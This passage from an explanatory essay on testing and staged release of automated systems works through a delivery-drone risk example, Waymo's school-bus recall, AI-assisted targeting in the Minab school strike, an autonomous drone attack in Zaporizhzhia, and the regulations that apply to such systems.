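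The company can also set its pass marks before the tests and pay an outside reviewer the same fee whatever the verdict. The reviewer needs to see the failed tests too. These remedies are sensible, but the evidence for them comes mostly from accident inquiries rather than experiments. A company could test the reviewer by planting an error in a copy of the case, such as an exposure figure from the wrong season, and seeing whether the reviewer finds it.

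### Choices short of full release

Narrowing the operating domain is often the easiest way to reduce risk. Suppose the drone doesn't operate in gardens where a hedge, shed or washing line could hide somebody, and the share of people who are hidden falls from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The injury rate from hidden people then falls from 8 to 1.6 per 10 million. Waymo also narrowed its operating domain in 2026. Its software could let a car drive into standing water, so it tightened the weather limits on its service while it worked on a repair, according to NHTSA. It also restricted freeway driving after some cars entered closed construction zones. Such limits work only if the system, or somebody in charge of it, can detect when conditions fall outside them.

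With supervision, a person watches each delivery and can stop it. At two minutes each, watching 1,000 deliveries a day takes about 33 hours. The company must also record what the drone would have done by itself, or the supervisor's interventions will make the drone look safer than it is.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines four levels of supervision for software agents. At the lowest, a person approves every action, and at the highest, the agent reports only afterwards. The paper also describes a "shadow mode" trial at a Vietnamese bank of an agent that checked new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches because a rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

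Tuan and Sanyal propose a certificate that applies to one version of an agent and one set of permitted tasks, with a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected. The conditional verdict is useful because a company that can only pass or fail an agent will be tempted to pass a doubtful one. But their best method for generating tests covered only 48.3 per cent of the relevant regulatory requirements, so an approval based on those tests would leave about half the requirements unexamined.

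The company could also limit the number of deliveries. Even if the drone injures two people per million deliveries, twice the target, a cap of 50,000 deliveries keeps the expected number of injuries to 0.1. The company has good reason not to release the drone if a single failure could kill several people or if no fallback is safe. But the vans used in its place might hurt more people than the drone would.

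### Staged release

In a staged release, the company raises the number of deliveries in steps and checks its estimates at each one. If nobody is hurt and E really is one in 1,000, it learns the following:

| Deliveries | Time at 1,000 a day | Upper bound on injuries per million | People who walked underneath | Uncertainty in E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20 days | 150 | 20 | ±44% |
| 50,000 | 7 weeks | 60 | 50 | ±28% |
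| 500,000 | 16 months | 6 | 500 | ±9% |
| 3 million | 8 years | 1 | 3,000 | ±4% |

The last column is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of people. After 500,000 deliveries, the bound on injuries is still six times the target, but the company knows the exposure to within about 10 per cent. It has also observed 500 of the relevant encounters, so it no longer has to guess how customers' families will behave around the drone. To count these encounters, it needs a separate camera or people checking a sample of recordings, because the drone's own log is incomplete.

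The early stages should include difficult gardens. If the company starts with retired couples who have bare lawns, it will measure the exposure only for customers like them. Each software update also needs its own small stage, in which part of the fleet flies the new version while the rest keeps the old one, so that the company can compare the two in the same weather.

### Signals that come before injuries

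Near misses are the most useful early signal because they are much more common than injuries. Suppose the corrected simulator predicts that the parcel will come within 50 centimetres of somebody's head in 1 per cent of encounters. The company should then see about five such cases in its first 500 encounters, long before it can expect an injury. If it sees 15, either the simulator or the drone has a problem.

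Changes in the number of fallbacks show up within days. The drone's detector should raise about 11 alarms per 1,000 deliveries, so a sudden rise suggests that it is encountering something new. A fall by half over a week is at least as worrying, because the detector may be failing to detect people. Complaints are harder to count but can reveal harms that no sensor records, such as a frightened horse in a neighbouring field. Neighbours need an easy way to complain, since they don't have the customer's app.

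The company should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the drone. Suppose it will stop all flights at the 11th near miss within the first 500 encounters. If the prediction of five near misses is right, the chance of an unnecessary withdrawal is about 1.4 per cent. If near misses are three times as common as predicted, the rule will stop the flights about 88 per cent of the time. A threshold of eight would catch more drones that are worse than predicted, but it would also ground a drone that matches the prediction about 13 per cent of the time.

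Injuries alone make a poor threshold. A drone that exactly meets the target has a 39 per cent chance of hurting at least one person in 500,000 deliveries, so one injury doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong, though it is a good reason to pause and find out what happened. Three injuries would be strong evidence against the estimate, but waiting for that evidence would mean letting more people get hurt.

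The threshold for stopping flights should be written down before release, because afterwards there is more pressure to keep flying. A manager with 400 parcels waiting can easily find a reason to call the 11th near miss unusual. Somebody whose pay doesn't depend on deliveries should have the power to stop flights.

### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's driverless taxis had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released software with a new way of predicting other road users' behaviour. Some taxis then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while its lights were still flashing.

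Waymo gives this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and in October its engineers traced a rise in such events to the new behaviour. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

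The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 times when Waymo's taxis illegally passed a school bus, once while a pupil was still in the road, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported the district's statement that five of these had occurred after Waymo announced a fix. Some of those taxis may not have received the fix yet. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo said its updated taxis did better than human drivers around school buses.

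A different failure followed on 12 January 2026, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo taxi in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

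On 9 November NHTSA announced a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA has not concluded that the remedy failed.

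The taxis still passed stopped buses after the update, but it may still have made this less common. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the period after the update covers most of a year. If there were 20 passings in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 35 school weeks, most would have come after the update even though the weekly rate had fallen by about 60 per cent. NHTSA's total is not public, and a proper comparison would also need the number of stopped buses that the taxis met.

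Testing could probably have caught the August fault. A stopped school bus belongs on any list of hazards drawn from traffic law. Waymo could have run the old and new software through the same simulated bus stops and looked for differences. The test would have needed to run until the bus retracted its stop arm, because a taxi that stopped correctly but drove off too early would pass a shorter test. Waymo doesn't state in the recall report whether it ran such a test before the August release.

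The January case calls for testing Waymo's human assistants, which the company could do by showing them recorded scenes with known answers and counting their mistakes. If taxis ask for help at one bus in ten, and assistants wrongly tell them to proceed in one answer out of 100, there will be one illegal passing per 1,000 buses, however good the software is.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab. News reports citing American officials attribute the strike to US forces. Estimates of the death toll range from more than 150 to 182, the figure reported by Iranian state media. Most of the dead were children. The school was on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which Just Security describes as lawful targets.

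*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the US and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that gathers intelligence and helps plan strikes. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths.

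Former officials and people familiar with the campaign disagreed, telling Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that the compound had probably been on a target list that analysts had compiled over decades. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an Iranian business listing named the school, but the analysts either missed this or didn't enter it in the database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

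*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) points to earlier American strikes with similar outcomes, including a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), published on the law blog Opinio Juris, argues that asking whether an AI system misidentified the school is too narrow, because software that speeds up targeting can spread an old error further and leave people less time to catch it. The two views are compatible, since an analyst could have made the original mistake years ago and a faster process could have removed the last chance to correct it.

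Official findings would help to settle this. An official said in a story carried by KEYT, a Californian television station, that investigators gave their findings to US Central Command in April. The official blamed the delay since then on failures that went back years and involved several layers of the process. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The findings don't seem to have become public by early December.

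On the present evidence, the military would have had to test the whole process, including the database and the people, to find the problem. Testers could add 100 former military sites that are now schools or clinics to a practice list, run the review at wartime speed and count how many pass. Suppose ten pass, and 1 per cent of the entries on a real list are similarly out of date. The US struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. On a list of that size, 130 entries would be out of date and 13 of those would pass the review.

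An audit would be simpler. Analysts could draw 300 entries at random and compare each with recent pictures and public maps. Even if they found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1 per cent, or 130 of 13,000 targets. Better estimates of collateral damage would not have helped, since they don't cover misidentified targets.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, for The New York Times, that the drone's operators had sent it to that station and left it to pick the exact target, probably propane tanks. The drone hit a wall as it approached.

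The evidence that the drone was autonomous comes mainly from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic staff. They say the drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas, and that the computer from this attack was unencrypted and held terrain images and code that listed the objects to attack. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report, about six drones flew in the group without sending radio signals. The newspaper's reporters saw two other drones from attacks on the city, and Nvidia confirmed that the computers inside were its own. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article.

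The deaths are well established. The drone was probably guided autonomously, but the evidence for this comes largely from one side's account. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous guidance killing civilians.

It is doubtful whether this counts as unintended harm. Local air defence officials say Russia has been aiming these drones at petrol pumps, propane tanks and recruitment centres. If the aim was to blow up a civilian petrol station, deaths nearby were easy to foresee, and a drone that cleared the wall might have killed more people. Better testing would have made the drone more accurate, but it would not have made the attack lawful.

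The crash itself is a more ordinary failure. One Ukrainian expert told Kramer that the drone had been "trained in virtual reality" to track certain objects. Test flights past real buildings of the same height could have shown whether it would clear them. But the drone had no radio link, so nobody could supervise it, call it off or receive a report of what it had detected. This would rule out all the checks that the delivery company can make after release.

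### What the rules require

The UN's new regulation on automated driving systems comes closest to the process described here. It requires manufacturers to manage safety throughout the vehicle's life, submit a safety case, let the authorities test the vehicle on tracks and roads, and monitor and report problems in service. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking this kind of approval, and NHTSA can order a recall if a vehicle proves defective. NHTSA also has a standing order on reporting crashes, but it doesn't cover incidents without a crash, such as a taxi passing a school bus without hitting anybody.

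The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to test them against measures and probability thresholds set in advance. Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The EU has postponed the main duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The act largely leaves cars and drones to the EU's vehicle and aviation rules and excludes military systems.

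Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether a new weapon's use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party to the protocol and reviews its weapons under its own policy. Article 36 prescribes no tests, and states don't have to publish their reviews or report accidents. Russia is bound by the protocol, but no review of the Zaporizhzhia drone seems to be public.

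In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that a treaty should also make the companies that build autonomous weapons liable. He wrote on 13 November, the week before governments were due to meet in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate such a treaty. He thinks the experts' draft covers human control before and during an attack but leaves a gap once jamming cuts the link to a drone, when nobody can check what the drone detected or why it struck.
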